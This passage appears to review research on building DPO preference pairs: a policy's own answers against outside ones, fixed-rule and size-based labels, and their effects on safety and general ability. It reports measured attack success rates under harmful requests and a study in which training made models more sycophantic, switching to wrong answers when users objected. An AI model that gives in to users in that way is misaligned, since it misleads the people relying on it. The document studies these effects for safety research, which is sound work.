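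If quality explains the earlier results, the two sets should work equally well on every test. If the stage of training itself matters, the SFT model should do better with the outside answers and the later copy with its own. If the type of task matters, both models should do better in mathematics with their own answers and in writing with the outside ones. If both models do better with their own answers on every test, distance from the policy hurts performance in a way that quality doesn't explain.

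## Safety training on answers from stronger models

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *More is Less* that with DPO, policies were safest after training on their own answers. They were least safe when every pair marked another model's answer as chosen and the policy's own as rejected. This is the opposite of what we might expect if another model's answers help when they are much better than the policy's own. A small model fresh from SFT still complies with many harmful requests, and a larger model can provide better replies.

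### Seven ways to build pairs

The researchers used six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, two each from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They first trained every model with SFT on 50,000 examples from UltraFeedback and 50,000 from SafeRLHF, a safety dataset with answers from several versions of Alpaca. They then built preference pairs for 10,000 SafeRLHF prompts in seven ways.

| Pairs | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Labeller |
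|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers | The policy's highest-scoring answer | The policy's lowest-scoring answer | Reward model |
| Peer pool | The highest-scoring answer from the six small models | The lowest-scoring answer from the same pool | Reward model |
| Full pool | The highest-scoring answer from the six small models, four larger open models and GPT-4o | The lowest-scoring answer from the same pool | Reward model |
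| Original pairs | SafeRLHF's chosen answer | SafeRLHF's rejected answer | People |
| Larger model over own | A larger open model's answer | The policy's answer | Fixed rule |
| GPT-4o over own | GPT-4o's answer | The policy's answer | Fixed rule |
| Dataset's choice over own | SafeRLHF's chosen answer | The policy's answer | Fixed rule |

The fixed rule always marked the outside answer as chosen, without anyone comparing it with the policy's own answer. Each policy trained for three epochs with a beta of 0.1. To test how the source affected general ability, the researchers also built pairs in the same ways from 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained separate policies on them.

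### Little difference on multiple-choice tests

The general tests were ARC, HellaSwag, Winogrande, MMLU and TruthfulQA, which cover science, common sense, academic knowledge and popular misconceptions. Llama-3.1-8B's average score was between 56% and 58% with each of the seven kinds of pairs. For each of the other five models, the averages were also within two points of each other. These averages show no gain from using data from several models, although Wang and colleagues write in their abstract that such data enhances general performance.

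Some individual scores did change. The newer Mistral model scored 37% on MMLU and 50% on TruthfulQA when trained to prefer GPT-4o's answers over its own. It scored 43% and 39% when both the preferred and rejected answers were its own. The two differences partly cancel in the average.

The type of test may explain much of the apparent contrast with safety. On these benchmarks, a model has to pick the right option, whereas the safety test evaluates what it writes. In experiments that compared written answers, such as Sun and colleagues' with Zephyr, the source also mattered for general instructions. Wang and colleagues report no general scores for the policies they trained on safety pairs, so their results would not show whether those policies lost general ability.

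### Attack success rates

For the safety test, each policy answered the first 100 requests in AdvBench. GPT-4o scored the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. The table gives the attack success rates in percent.

| Pairs | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral v0.1 | Mistral v0.3 | Qwen2 | Qwen2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14.3 |
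| Full pool | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
| Original pairs | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 25.7 |
| Peer pool | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28.3 |
| GPT-4o over own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 53.8 |
| Larger model over own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 54.8 |
| Dataset's choice over own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 56.5 |

For every model, training on the three kinds of pairs labelled by a fixed rule led to higher attack success rates than training on the other four. Wang and colleagues report the same overall pattern with 10,000 prompts from HH-RLHF.

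The smaller gaps are much less certain. With 100 requests, the 95% confidence interval is about 10% to 24% for a measured rate of 16%, and about 18% to 35% for a rate of 26%. For Llama 3.1 alone, the policy's own answers might therefore be no safer than the peer pool. The evidence that they are safer is that they had the lowest rate for all six models. If the full pool were equally good, that would happen by chance once in 64 times, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests because all six models answered the same requests.

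Wang and colleagues do not report the attack success rate of the SFT models before DPO, so it is unclear whether the worst pairs made the policies more dangerous or just failed to make them safer.

### The shortcut explanation

Wang and colleagues think the policies learned to recognise which model had written an answer instead of what made it safe. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers and the policy wrote the rejected ones, the DPO loss dropped almost to zero within a few steps. When the policy wrote both, the loss fell slowly and stayed fairly high.

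A loss that low can come from a very small change in the policy. A loss of 0.01 needs a reward margin of about 4.6, which at a beta of 0.1 is a difference of 46 between the two log-ratios. If the two answers have 400 tokens in total, the policy can reach that difference by making each token in the chosen answer about 12% more likely and each token in the rejected answer about 11% less likely. If the chosen and rejected answers differ consistently in style, the policy could make such changes in every pair without learning which requests to refuse.

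The researchers trained a linear classifier to measure how easily it could tell chosen answers from rejected ones. The classifier adds up weighted features of an answer to estimate whether it was chosen. It separated GPT-4o's answers from the policy's almost perfectly. When the policy had written both answers, the classifier's scores for chosen and rejected answers overlapped.

Wang and colleagues then plotted the classifier's loss against the attack success rate for every model and kind of pair. The safest policies came from moderately separable pairs. The researchers suggest that a policy learns shortcuts from pairs that are too easy to separate, and that pairs that are too hard to separate may have weak or inconsistent labels.

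They also looked for the features behind the shortcut. Starting from pairs with the dataset's choice over the policy's own answer, which had given an attack success rate of 51%, they tried three changes:

- The policy's answers to SafeRLHF prompts were much longer than the dataset's. Matching the average lengths gave a rate of 49%.
- Some of the policy's answers contained stray formatting, such as leftover speaker labels. Removing it gave 60%.
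- GPT-4 rated how relevant each answer was to its prompt. Keeping only pairs with equal ratings gave 53%.

On 100 requests, none of these rates clearly differs from 51%. The researchers conclude that more complex features must be responsible. They changed one feature at a time, so the others could still have revealed the author. But one would also expect the controls to fail if style was not the main problem.

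### Labels without a comparison

The original pairs have the same chosen answers as the pairs that use the policy's own answers as the rejected ones. The average attack success rate was 25.7% with the original pairs and 56.5% with the other set. Neither the quality of the chosen answers nor their distance from what the policy would write can explain this difference. The two sets differ in their rejected answers and in how the pairs got their labels.

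People had compared the two answers in the original pairs. In the other set, a rule marked the policy's answer as rejected, even if it was safer. The policy's answer could often have been the safer one, because the policy had already trained on 50,000 safety examples. Whenever it refused a request that the dataset's answer fulfilled, the pair trained it to comply. When both answers were refusals, lowering the probability of one could still make refusals in general less likely, through likelihood displacement.

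Models trained on the three kinds of pairs labelled by a fixed rule had average attack success rates of 54% to 57%. With labels from people or a reward model, the averages were 14% to 28%. When a reward model labelled the pairs, replacing the policy's own answers with answers from a pool raised the rate by only 8 to 14 points. This suggests that the fixed rule raised the rate more than the outside answers did, although the reward model also had several answers to choose from and could pick pairs with a larger difference in safety.

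Wang and colleagues describe a condition in which a reward model picks the best and worst answers from a pool written by the policy and by GPT-4o or a larger model, but they report no results for it. A rate of about 20% would suggest that the fixed rule is the main problem, while a rate of about 50% would suggest that the main problem is mixing answers from different models.

Work on imitation also suggests that a strong model isn't necessarily a good safety teacher. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 still produced harmful answers. It attributes this to DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, which sometimes didn't identify a request as harmful, or did and then went into problematic detail anyway. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026), the safety of the trained model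 did not rise in proportion to its teacher's size or capability.

For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia labelled preference pairs by behaviour, preferring safe answers to unsafe ones for harmful prompts and ordinary answers to unnecessary refusals for harmless prompts. Nvidia used these pairs to train a reward model, but the same rule would work for DPO.

### Is separability a useful warning?

Good preference data can also be easy to separate. For example, a perfectly labelled dataset would be easy to separate if every chosen answer refused and every rejected answer complied. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) found that chosen and rejected answers from ordinary preference datasets had clearly different average activations inside the model, although the two groups mostly overlapped. One of the clearest separations was in Nectar, which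 had the third-highest score among the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues compared. The paper attributes the weaker separation in HH-RLHF to noisier labels.

A low classifier loss can therefore mean either that the labels are clean or that style reveals which model wrote each answer. To tell which, one could run the trained classifier on pairs of refusals, one written by the policy and one by the outside model. If it still scores the outside model's refusal much higher, it has probably learned to recognise which model wrote the answer.

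Wang and colleagues' plot doesn't make this distinction either. The pairs labelled by a fixed rule are also the ones whose chosen and rejected answers come from different sources, so high separability could accompany poor safety even if the policy never used a stylistic shortcut.

### When the safety measures disagree

Wang and colleagues also report a second, keyword-based attack success rate, which counts an attack as successful if the answer contains none of a list of typical refusal phrases. For Llama 2, this rate is 66% with the policy's own answers and 42% with the full pool, whereas the rates based on GPT-4o's scores are 10% and 25%. By the keyword measure, the full pool does best or ties for best with all six models.

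The keyword measure is probably the less reliable of the two. After the older Mistral model was trained on the peer pool, 89 of its 100 answers contained no listed refusal phrase, but GPT-4o scored only three of its answers as fully harmful, and their average score was 1.15. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, saw similar errors when they tested a small Brazilian-Portuguese model. Their automatic check counted six of 218 answers to harmful requests as non-refusals, but when they read those six, they found four refusals in unexpected wording and only one real failure.

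The full pool may do well on keywords because it includes answers from commercial and chat-tuned models, which tend to refuse in stock phrases. In the one example Wang and colleagues give, the policy trained on the full pool begins its answer with "Sorry, but I can't", while the policy trained on its own answers calls the request inappropriate for the platform.

GPT-4o's scores have problems too. In the same example, it gave three other policies a 5 for describing what a harmful program should be able to do, although none of them wrote the program. The scores still support the main result because the gap between the fixed rule and the other labellers is so large, but they are much weaker evidence that the policy's own answers work better than the full pool.

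The size of an effect can also depend on the benchmark. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained two versions of a model with DPO on Chatbot Arena votes and measured how much their refusal rates fell. The rates fell by 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points on AdvBench, but by 11.7 and 15.5 points on the unsafe prompts in XSTest.

Wang and colleagues also did not test for unnecessary refusals.

### Other experiments with a model's own refusals

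In *Index SLM Technical Report*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer to changing only who wrote the chosen answers. They prepared two versions of the safety pairs for a 1.9-billion-parameter chat model at Bilibili, a Chinese video platform. In both versions, the chosen answer was a refusal and the rejected answer was the SFT model's ordinary response. People wrote the refusals in one version, and the SFT model wrote them in the other after being instructed to refuse.

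Training on the human-written refusals, but not on the model's own, made the model refuse too often and forget other abilities. The SFT model had assigned the human-written refusals very low probability, so training had to change the model more. Li and colleagues give no figures, but the result supports using a model's own answers even when the labels are sound. In *More is Less*, outside answers had the opposite side effect and left the policies too willing to comply. This contrast fits the idea that the fixed rule caused much of that compliance.

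The broadest evidence comes from imitation training rather than DPO. In *ThinkSafe*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) told reasoning models that a prompt was harmful and that they should refuse it. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned each model on those of its own answers that a safety classifier accepted. Their safety score averages the rates of harmful answers on three benchmarks and the rate of unnecessary refusals on a fourth, so lower is better.

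Training on a model's own answers gave the best score for six of seven models. It lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 19.6 to 4.5, while the best method that used a stronger teacher lowered it to 15.4. Lee and colleagues used the same classifier to filter the training answers and to identify harmful answers in the tests, which probably favours their method over those that used a different filter.

Their results also include two cases where outside answers were better for safety:

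- For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, a dataset from a larger teacher gave a score of 13.6, compared with 19.1 for the model's own answers. The teacher's data also raised unnecessary refusals to 12.0%, from 0.4% before training, and lowered average reasoning accuracy by about three points.
- Training the smaller DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B on answers from Qwen3-1.7B improved its score by 14.3 points. Its own answers improved it by only 8.0. The outside answers again reduced its reasoning ability.

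These cases suggest that training on outside answers can teach a model safety well but weaken its other abilities. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tries to avoid this loss by having the model rewrite outside refusals in its own words before it is trained on them.

A model's own answers also help little if it can't produce good ones. Lee and colleagues sampled five answers per prompt without the instruction to refuse and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. After training, Qwen3-8B scored 21.3, slightly worse than before. A prompt that the model answers safely half the time has only a 1 in 32 chance of passing this filter, so most of the remaining prompts were ones it already handled well.

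Asking a model to correct itself can fail as well. According to *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025), Gemma-2 and Qwen-2.5 often failed to notice harmful content in their own answers. *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) describes training Llama 3-8B on its own revised answers, first with SFT and then with DPO. The attack success rate fell from 71% to 42%, but some replies ended by repeating a sentence over and over. The paper attributes this to repeated emojis in the model's revisions, which the model had learned to imitate.

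*Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) used DPO to train AI agents on their own answers and reduced policy violations with very few pairs. An automated check labeled each run by whether it had broken a policy. On a type of attack absent from training, the share of runs that broke the policy fell from 29.5% before DPO to 17.3% with 28 training pairs and 9.2% with 113. The share of tasks completed hardly changed. These figures come from a single random seed.

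Menezes and colleagues had less success with an earlier version of their Brazilian model. They paired its own refusals with its own harmful answers and trained it with DPO until the average reward margin was 1.03 and the reward accuracy was close to 100%. The model still refused none of 16 new harmful requests, though with so few requests its true refusal rate could be as high as about 19%.

Displacement wasn't the cause, because the chosen refusals had an average implicit reward of +0.85. At a beta of 0.1, that makes a typical refusal almost 5,000 times as likely as before. But if its original probability was one in a billion, the model would still almost never write it. More training might have helped, since a pair with a margin of 1.03 still has about half its initial weight. Menezes and colleagues instead switched to SFT on a mix of refusals, helpful answers and general data, and the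 next version of the model refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests.

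## Labelling by model size instead of by judgement

In the safety experiments, the worst pairs came from a fixed rule that always marked an outside answer as better than the policy's own. Some developers of open models now use a similar rule. They take two models from the same family, have both answer every prompt, and mark the larger model's answer as chosen without comparing the answers. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, found that such pairs can improve a policy that is already about as good as the larger model. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tried the rule on other models and found that it mostly produced little or no improvement.

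### Preferring a weak answer to a weaker one

The "delta" is the difference in quality between the chosen and the rejected answer. According to the hypothesis, this difference can be enough to improve a policy even when imitating the chosen answers would make it worse.

Geng and colleagues first tested this on UltraFeedback. They removed every answer from models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, and trained two Llama models on what remained. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the chosen answers lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while training it with DPO on the pairs raised the score from 63.9 to 64.5.

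The effect was much larger in a toy experiment. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer, and 4.4 after training to imitate answers with three headings. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings was preferred to one with two, it averaged 81.1, and nearly every word became a heading. With the labels reversed, the average was 1.1, and with three headings in both answers, it was 6.1.

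The DPO loss sets no limit on how far the policy can shift towards the chosen answers. This helps when the chosen answers are better than the rejected ones. But if the chosen answers, which come from the larger model, merely have more headings, the policy may learn to add headings instead.

In a third experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained to prefer its own answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter model. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, even though none of the chosen answers was better than what it could already write. With the labels reversed, the average fell to 63.2. Both changes are small, but they are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

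### A student better than both its teachers

Geng and colleagues also prove that the method can work in a very simple setting, where each model is a linear classifier. An input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and its correct label depends on which side of a plane it falls. The direction $\theta^*$ at right angles to that plane defines the perfect classifier. Any other classifier has its own direction $\theta$, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between the two:

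$$\text{accuracy} = 1 - \frac{\text{angle}(\theta,\theta^*)}{180^\circ}$$

A student with 80% accuracy is therefore 36° away from $\theta^*$. Suppose it has two teachers, with accuracies of 70% and 60%, which are 54° and 72° away. Both teachers label every input, and the student trains to prefer the first teacher's label to the second's. Where the teachers agree, the two labels cancel out. Averaged over all inputs, the student moves in the direction

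$$\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|} - \frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|}$$

where $\theta_c$ is the better teacher and $\theta_r$ the worse one. The part of this step that points towards $\theta^*$ has a length of $\cos 54^\circ - \cos 72^\circ$, or about 0.28. It is positive whenever the first teacher is more accurate than the second, however good the student already is.

The rest of the step comes from the teachers' errors. When $d$ is large, these errors are usually almost at right angles to the student's errors, so they seldom reinforce the student's errors. Geng and colleagues calculate that with these accuracies and more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of randomly drawn teacher pairs would improve the student.

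The improvement can be tiny, though. If all the errors are at right angles, the student's accuracy peaks at about 80.2%. Training about twice as long removes the gain, and training indefinitely lowers the accuracy to 57%, below both teachers. The accuracy falls because the two teachers repeat the same errors on every input. With ten pairs of teachers whose errors are unrelated, the errors would partly cancel out and the peak would be about 81.7%. The theory explains why a student can become more accurate than its teachers, and it also gives a reason to use more than two teachers.

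### Matching the Tülu 3 data without a judge

The main experiment used the open model Tülu 3 8B. Its developers had built preference data from 271,000 prompts, with answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored the answers, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the SFT model but replaced all the answers with ones from two small models and labelled these by model size. The scores below are averages over 11 benchmarks.

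| Training data | Chosen model's own score | Policy's score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3's judged data | – | 63.0 |

The best small pair matched the judged data. Generating its answers took about 6% of the computation, and there was no judge to pay.

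The average somewhat understates how strong the chosen model was. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1 on the MATH benchmark, twice the policy's 31.2. The policy's rise to 42.6 was one of its largest gains, and it looks more like ordinary learning from a better teacher. The Llama pair gives a cleaner example on GSM8K, where the policy rose from 76.0 to 81.5 although the chosen model scored only 75.7.

AlpacaEval 2, where the policy's win rate rose from 12.2% to 36.1%, accounts for about a third of the best pair's gain and nearly all of its small lead over the judged data. Without that benchmark, the two datasets are almost exactly tied, which is still impressive given the difference in cost.

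### Which differences help

Geng and colleagues then built 21 datasets, one for each pair of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5. The policy's score rose with the average difference in rating up to a difference of about 0.55, then levelled off. The Tülu 3 data fitted the same curve.

The quality of the chosen answers mattered less. Better answers helped until the model that wrote them was about as good as the policy, and made little difference after that, although *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches a different conclusion. Imitating the chosen answers improved the policy only when they came from a stronger model, and it helped more as that model got better. But DPO with chosen answers from the 3-billion-parameter model improved the policy more than imitating the 72-billion-parameter model did.

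Two of the 21 datasets lowered the policy's score. Both took their chosen answers from the 72-billion-parameter model and their rejected answers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. The probabilities of both the chosen and rejected answers fell during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the policy was learning to avoid answers much better than its own. If so, a developer should check that the model supplying the chosen answers is strong enough and that the model supplying the rejected answers is weak enough.

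GPT-4o relabelled the best small pair's answers to test whether a judge would have helped. It agreed with the size rule on 80.5% of the answer pairs. The policy scored 62.9 when trained on GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 when trained on the size labels. GPT-4o's labels gave a higher score on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) and a lower one on MATH (40.6 against 42.6).

The recipe also worked on a second open model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT. Its score rose from 50.0 to 55.0 with the pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, and to 54.8 with its own judged dataset.

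Model size is a less reliable guide on hard questions. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares size labels with reference answers. Exact matching could separate fewer than a quarter of all pairs, because in most of the others both answers were wrong. Among the pairs it could separate, the size label was right for 84.5% to 89.1% on agentic tasks but only 66.3% to 66.8% on reasoning tasks.

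In another pair the paper describes, the 7-billion-parameter version of ZeroSearch, a family of models trained with simulated search results, was preferred to the 3-billion-parameter version. Training on this pair lowered Qwen3-8B's score on MuSiQue, a question-answering benchmark, by 1.3 points. The suggested reason is that the two versions had trained on tasks of different difficulty and so had learned different things, which would make size a poor measure of the difference between them.

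### Size labels in Olmo 3

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models trained with size labels. For the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, the developers paired chosen answers from Qwen3 32B with rejected answers from Qwen3 0.6B on 200,000 prompts. Both Qwen models wrote out their reasoning. Few open models did so at the time, which made it hard to assemble the varied pool of answers that a judge needs.

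The developers tested two uses of Qwen3 32B's answers on a trial version with 7 billion parameters, which averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks before this stage. Further SFT on those answers lowered the average to 64.5, with scores falling on all ten benchmarks. DPO with the same answers as chosen and Qwen3 0.6B's as rejected raised the average from 70.3 to 72.9. With DPO, the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 58.8 to 66.3, but the IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

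Qwen3 32B itself averaged 83.2, so this isn't a case of learning from weak teachers. The developers think its answers were no longer worth imitating after SFT on even better data. Whatever the reason, the policy could still learn from the contrast within preference pairs after imitation had stopped helping.

The gain also persisted after further training. The developers ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, once from the SFT model and once from the DPO model. The average score was 71.9 starting from the SFT model and 74.1 starting from the DPO model.

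For Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers without writing out its reasoning first, the developers used both approaches. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes the mix as 125,000 size-labelled pairs, 125,000 pairs drawn from a pool of 23 models and judged by GPT-4.1, and 10,000 multi-turn conversations. The Olmo developers report that the two kinds of pairs brought complementary gains, which suggests that size labels were not a full substitute for the judge.

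### What reasoning models learn from the pairs

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which differences between preferred and rejected solutions help a model improve at mathematics. They trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model from Nvidia, on pairs of solutions from two small reasoning models in the same family, always labelling s1-7B's solution as better than s1-3B's without checking whether the solutions were correct. Nemotron-8B improved about as much as it did when trained on DeepSeek-R1's much better solutions, which the researchers had sorted into correct and incorrect ones.

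They then kept s1-3B as the rejected model and used increasingly strong chosen models, up to 49 billion parameters. Scores in mathematics hardly changed, but scores in science and coding, which were not in the training data, rose steadily. An AI judge also found larger differences in reasoning quality. On a five-point scale, the average difference in step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before) grew from 0.96 to 2.08.

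Lee and colleagues tested whether correct final answers explain most of the benefit. They took solutions from a single model, Nemotron-4B, and built pairs with every combination of correct and incorrect answers. Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% in mathematics before training. Training it on pairs that preferred correct answers to incorrect ones gave the best result, 73.0%. Pairs that preferred one incorrect answer to another gave the worst, 71.9%. Every combination improved the score, even preferring an incorrect answer to a correct one.

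Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal lies in the quality of the reasoning. But a solution with a wrong answer should usually contain worse reasoning than one with a right answer, so training a model to prefer it should do harm. Coin-toss labels on Arena votes also raised a model's score. DPO may improve these policies a little for reasons unrelated to the labels, and a control with random labels would have shown how much.

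They also selected pairs by how much the two responses differed in quality. A policy trained on 5,000 of the 16,500 pairs from s1-32B and s1-3B scored within 0.65 points of the full dataset's 60% on hard mathematics. Step coherence was the most reliable measure for selecting pairs. They did not compare these subsets with 5,000 random pairs, so the subsets may have done well partly because the full dataset was larger than necessary.

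### Sycophancy from the larger model

Larger and smaller models differ in more than quality. Blank and colleagues studied how one such difference, the tendency to give in to a user who is wrong, appears in Olmo 3's data. They asked the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all of them could answer, then objected to the correct answer with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" The sycophancy rate is how often a model switched to a wrong answer.

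For Olmo 3 7B, the rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. Training only on the judged pairs produced less than half of that increase, while training only on the size-labelled pairs raised the rate to 35%. Swapping the size labels, so that Qwen3 0.6B's answers were the chosen ones, lowered it to 0.6%.

Qwen3 32B gave in 22.5 times as often as Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained 15 policies on different pairs of models from three families and found that the logarithm of each pair's ratio explained about three quarters of the variation in how often the policies gave in. They also saw the effect in Tülu 3. DPO on its judged data slightly reduced sycophancy, but the rate more than doubled when they replaced the answers with those of Qwen3 32B and 0.6B.

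Reading the data would not have revealed the problem. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and an AI judge found that the chosen answers endorsed the user's view slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.9% against 6.4%). Removing the 60,000 pairs that looked most responsible barely helped, although the same method had worked for another fault. The policy seems to have learned the trait from small differences spread over the whole dataset.

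The test is narrow and allows only a short answer with no explanation. Qwen3 0.6B may be less sycophantic simply because what the user has just said affects its answers less. In that case, the policy learned from the larger model to respond more to the user, which is mostly desirable, and became more sycophantic as a result.

### How well style predicts a size label

Curci and colleagues give a formula for how visible such differences are. Any feature that an answer either has or lacks, such as bullet points, appears in a share $p$ of the larger model's answers and a share $q$ of the smaller model's. Someone who sees only this feature has to guess which answer in a pair is the chosen one.

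If only one answer has the feature, the guesser picks that one. If both or neither have it, the guesser tosses a coin. When the two models write independently, the guess is right with probability

$$p(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[pq + (1-p)(1-q)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(p-q)$$

The first term covers pairs in which only the chosen answer has the feature, and the second is half of the ties. If the smaller model shows the feature more often, the guesser picks the answer without it. The accuracy in both cases is

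$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p-q|}{2}$$

With rates of 0.8 and 0.3, only the chosen answer has the feature in 56% of pairs, only the rejected one has it in 6%, and the other 38% are ties. The guesser is right in the first 56% and in half of the ties, which makes 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs. The formula also holds when the answers aren't independent, because the share of pairs where only the chosen answer has the feature minus the share where only the rejected one has it is always $p - q$.

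More data from the same two models doesn't reduce this accuracy, and an average over all prompts can understate it. Suppose the larger model uses a feature in 90% of its mathematics answers and 10% of its chat answers, and the smaller model does the opposite. If half the prompts are mathematics and half are chat, both models use the feature half the time, and the formula gives 50%. But a policy that distinguishes mathematics from chat can still predict the label 90% of the time.

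With many generators, $p - q$ becomes an average over all the pairs. If a model that uses many bullet points writes the rejected answer as often as the chosen one, that habit doesn't help predict the label. The average doesn't shrink to zero if better models generally write longer answers, or if the judge favours longer answers. Curci and colleagues assume that the judge considers only real quality, which no AI judge quite does.

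### Single pairs against a judged pool

The formula shows that a shortcut exists but not that a policy will take it, so Curci and colleagues trained several policies on the dataset made for OLMo2-1B-SFT, in which an AI judge had ranked answers from many models. They then kept the prompts, replaced the answers with those of one pair of models at a time, and labelled them by model size. The table shows the change in each policy's average score, in percentage points, across four benchmarks for OLMo2-1B-SFT and seven for the others.

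| Policy | Judged answers from many models | Single pairs, average of five | Single pairs, worst to best | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B-SFT | +4.80 | −0.14 | −0.88 to +0.67 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.15 to +1.32 | +1.45 |
| Gemma2-2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +0.32 to +1.64 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | −1.02 to +0.98 | +0.54 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | −0.71 to +0.80 | +0.06 |

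For the four smaller policies, no single pair came close to the judged data. Two of the five single pairs did slightly better than the judged data for Mistral-7B, but that model gained little from any of the data.

Curci and colleagues think the policies learned the generators' habits, because reward accuracy during training was about 27% higher with single pairs even though the benchmark scores were lower. They argue that the two datasets differ only in such habits, since the prompts and the underlying difference in quality are the same. But new answers may not have the same difference in quality. A model with 32 billion parameters may beat one with 0.6 billion by so much that the pairs are easy to rank on merit.

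Length was the most obvious habit. The last column of the next table gives the change in OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score.

| Data | Chosen answer is longer | Median difference in characters | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged answers from many models | 55% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.53 |
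| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.88 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.44 |

Length can't be the main problem for this policy, because the two OLMo pairs have almost no length gap and still lowered its score. Curci and colleagues also used a form of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by the answer's length.

They next looked at formatting in answers to GSM8K problems. They gave a simple classifier 11 features, such as bold text, numbered lists and the marker before the final answer. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, where 50% is chance. It was 83% for one pair of generators and 100% for another, which they had picked as an extreme case. They give no figure for the judged data. As with the linear classifier in the safety experiments, easy separation is only a sign that a shortcut was available.

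Another possible reason for OLMo2-1B-SFT's losses is that some rejected answers were too good. In both OLMo pairs, the rejected answers came from OLMo2-1B-Instruct, the finished version of the model being trained. It scores 67.5% on GSM8K, while the SFT model scores 51.9%. Gemma 2 9B, the rejected model in the third losing pair, scores 79.5%. Geng and colleagues had also seen losses when the rejected model was much stronger than the policy. This can't be the full explanation, since Qwen2-1.5B did best when OLMo 2 32B's answers were preferred over OLMo 2 1B's.

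### Adding generators without a judge

If generators' habits are the problem, using more generators should help even without a judge. Curci and colleagues sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and a coding test. For each prompt, they picked two tiers, drew one model from each, and marked the answer from the higher tier as chosen.

This improved on the average single pair for three of the four policies, but for those three it closed only about 15% to 40% of the gap to the judged data. Much of the gain came from IFEval, one of the tests used to rank the generators. Qwen1.5-4B gained 9.1 points on IFEval but lost an average of 0.9 points on the other six benchmarks.

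The design may have limited the benefit. The three models in the top tier wrote only chosen answers, and the three in the bottom tier wrote only rejected ones. Only the middle tier's models wrote both, so the habits of the other six still revealed whether an answer was chosen or rejected. A judge who compares individual answers would sometimes prefer the weaker model's, so a model's habits would no longer determine the label.

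A smaller test changed fewer things at once by mixing seven of the eight models from the single pairs and keeping the size rule. Average scores rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points over the average single pair for three policies and were practically unchanged for the fourth. More variety probably helps, but in these experiments it explains only a small part of the judged data's advantage.

### Why the two sets of results differ

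The closest comparison between the two papers uses two sizes of the same model, each trained on the prompts from its own judged dataset. The table gives the average gain on the four tests both papers used: IFEval, TruthfulQA, GSM8K and MATH. The papers didn't run these tests in exactly the same way.

| Policy | Single pairs | Judged data |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT (Geng and colleagues) | +6.1 | +7.0 |
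| OLMo2-1B-SFT (Curci and colleagues) | −0.1 | +4.8 |

The choice of benchmarks therefore can't account for the disagreement, and neither can a mismatch between prompts and policy.

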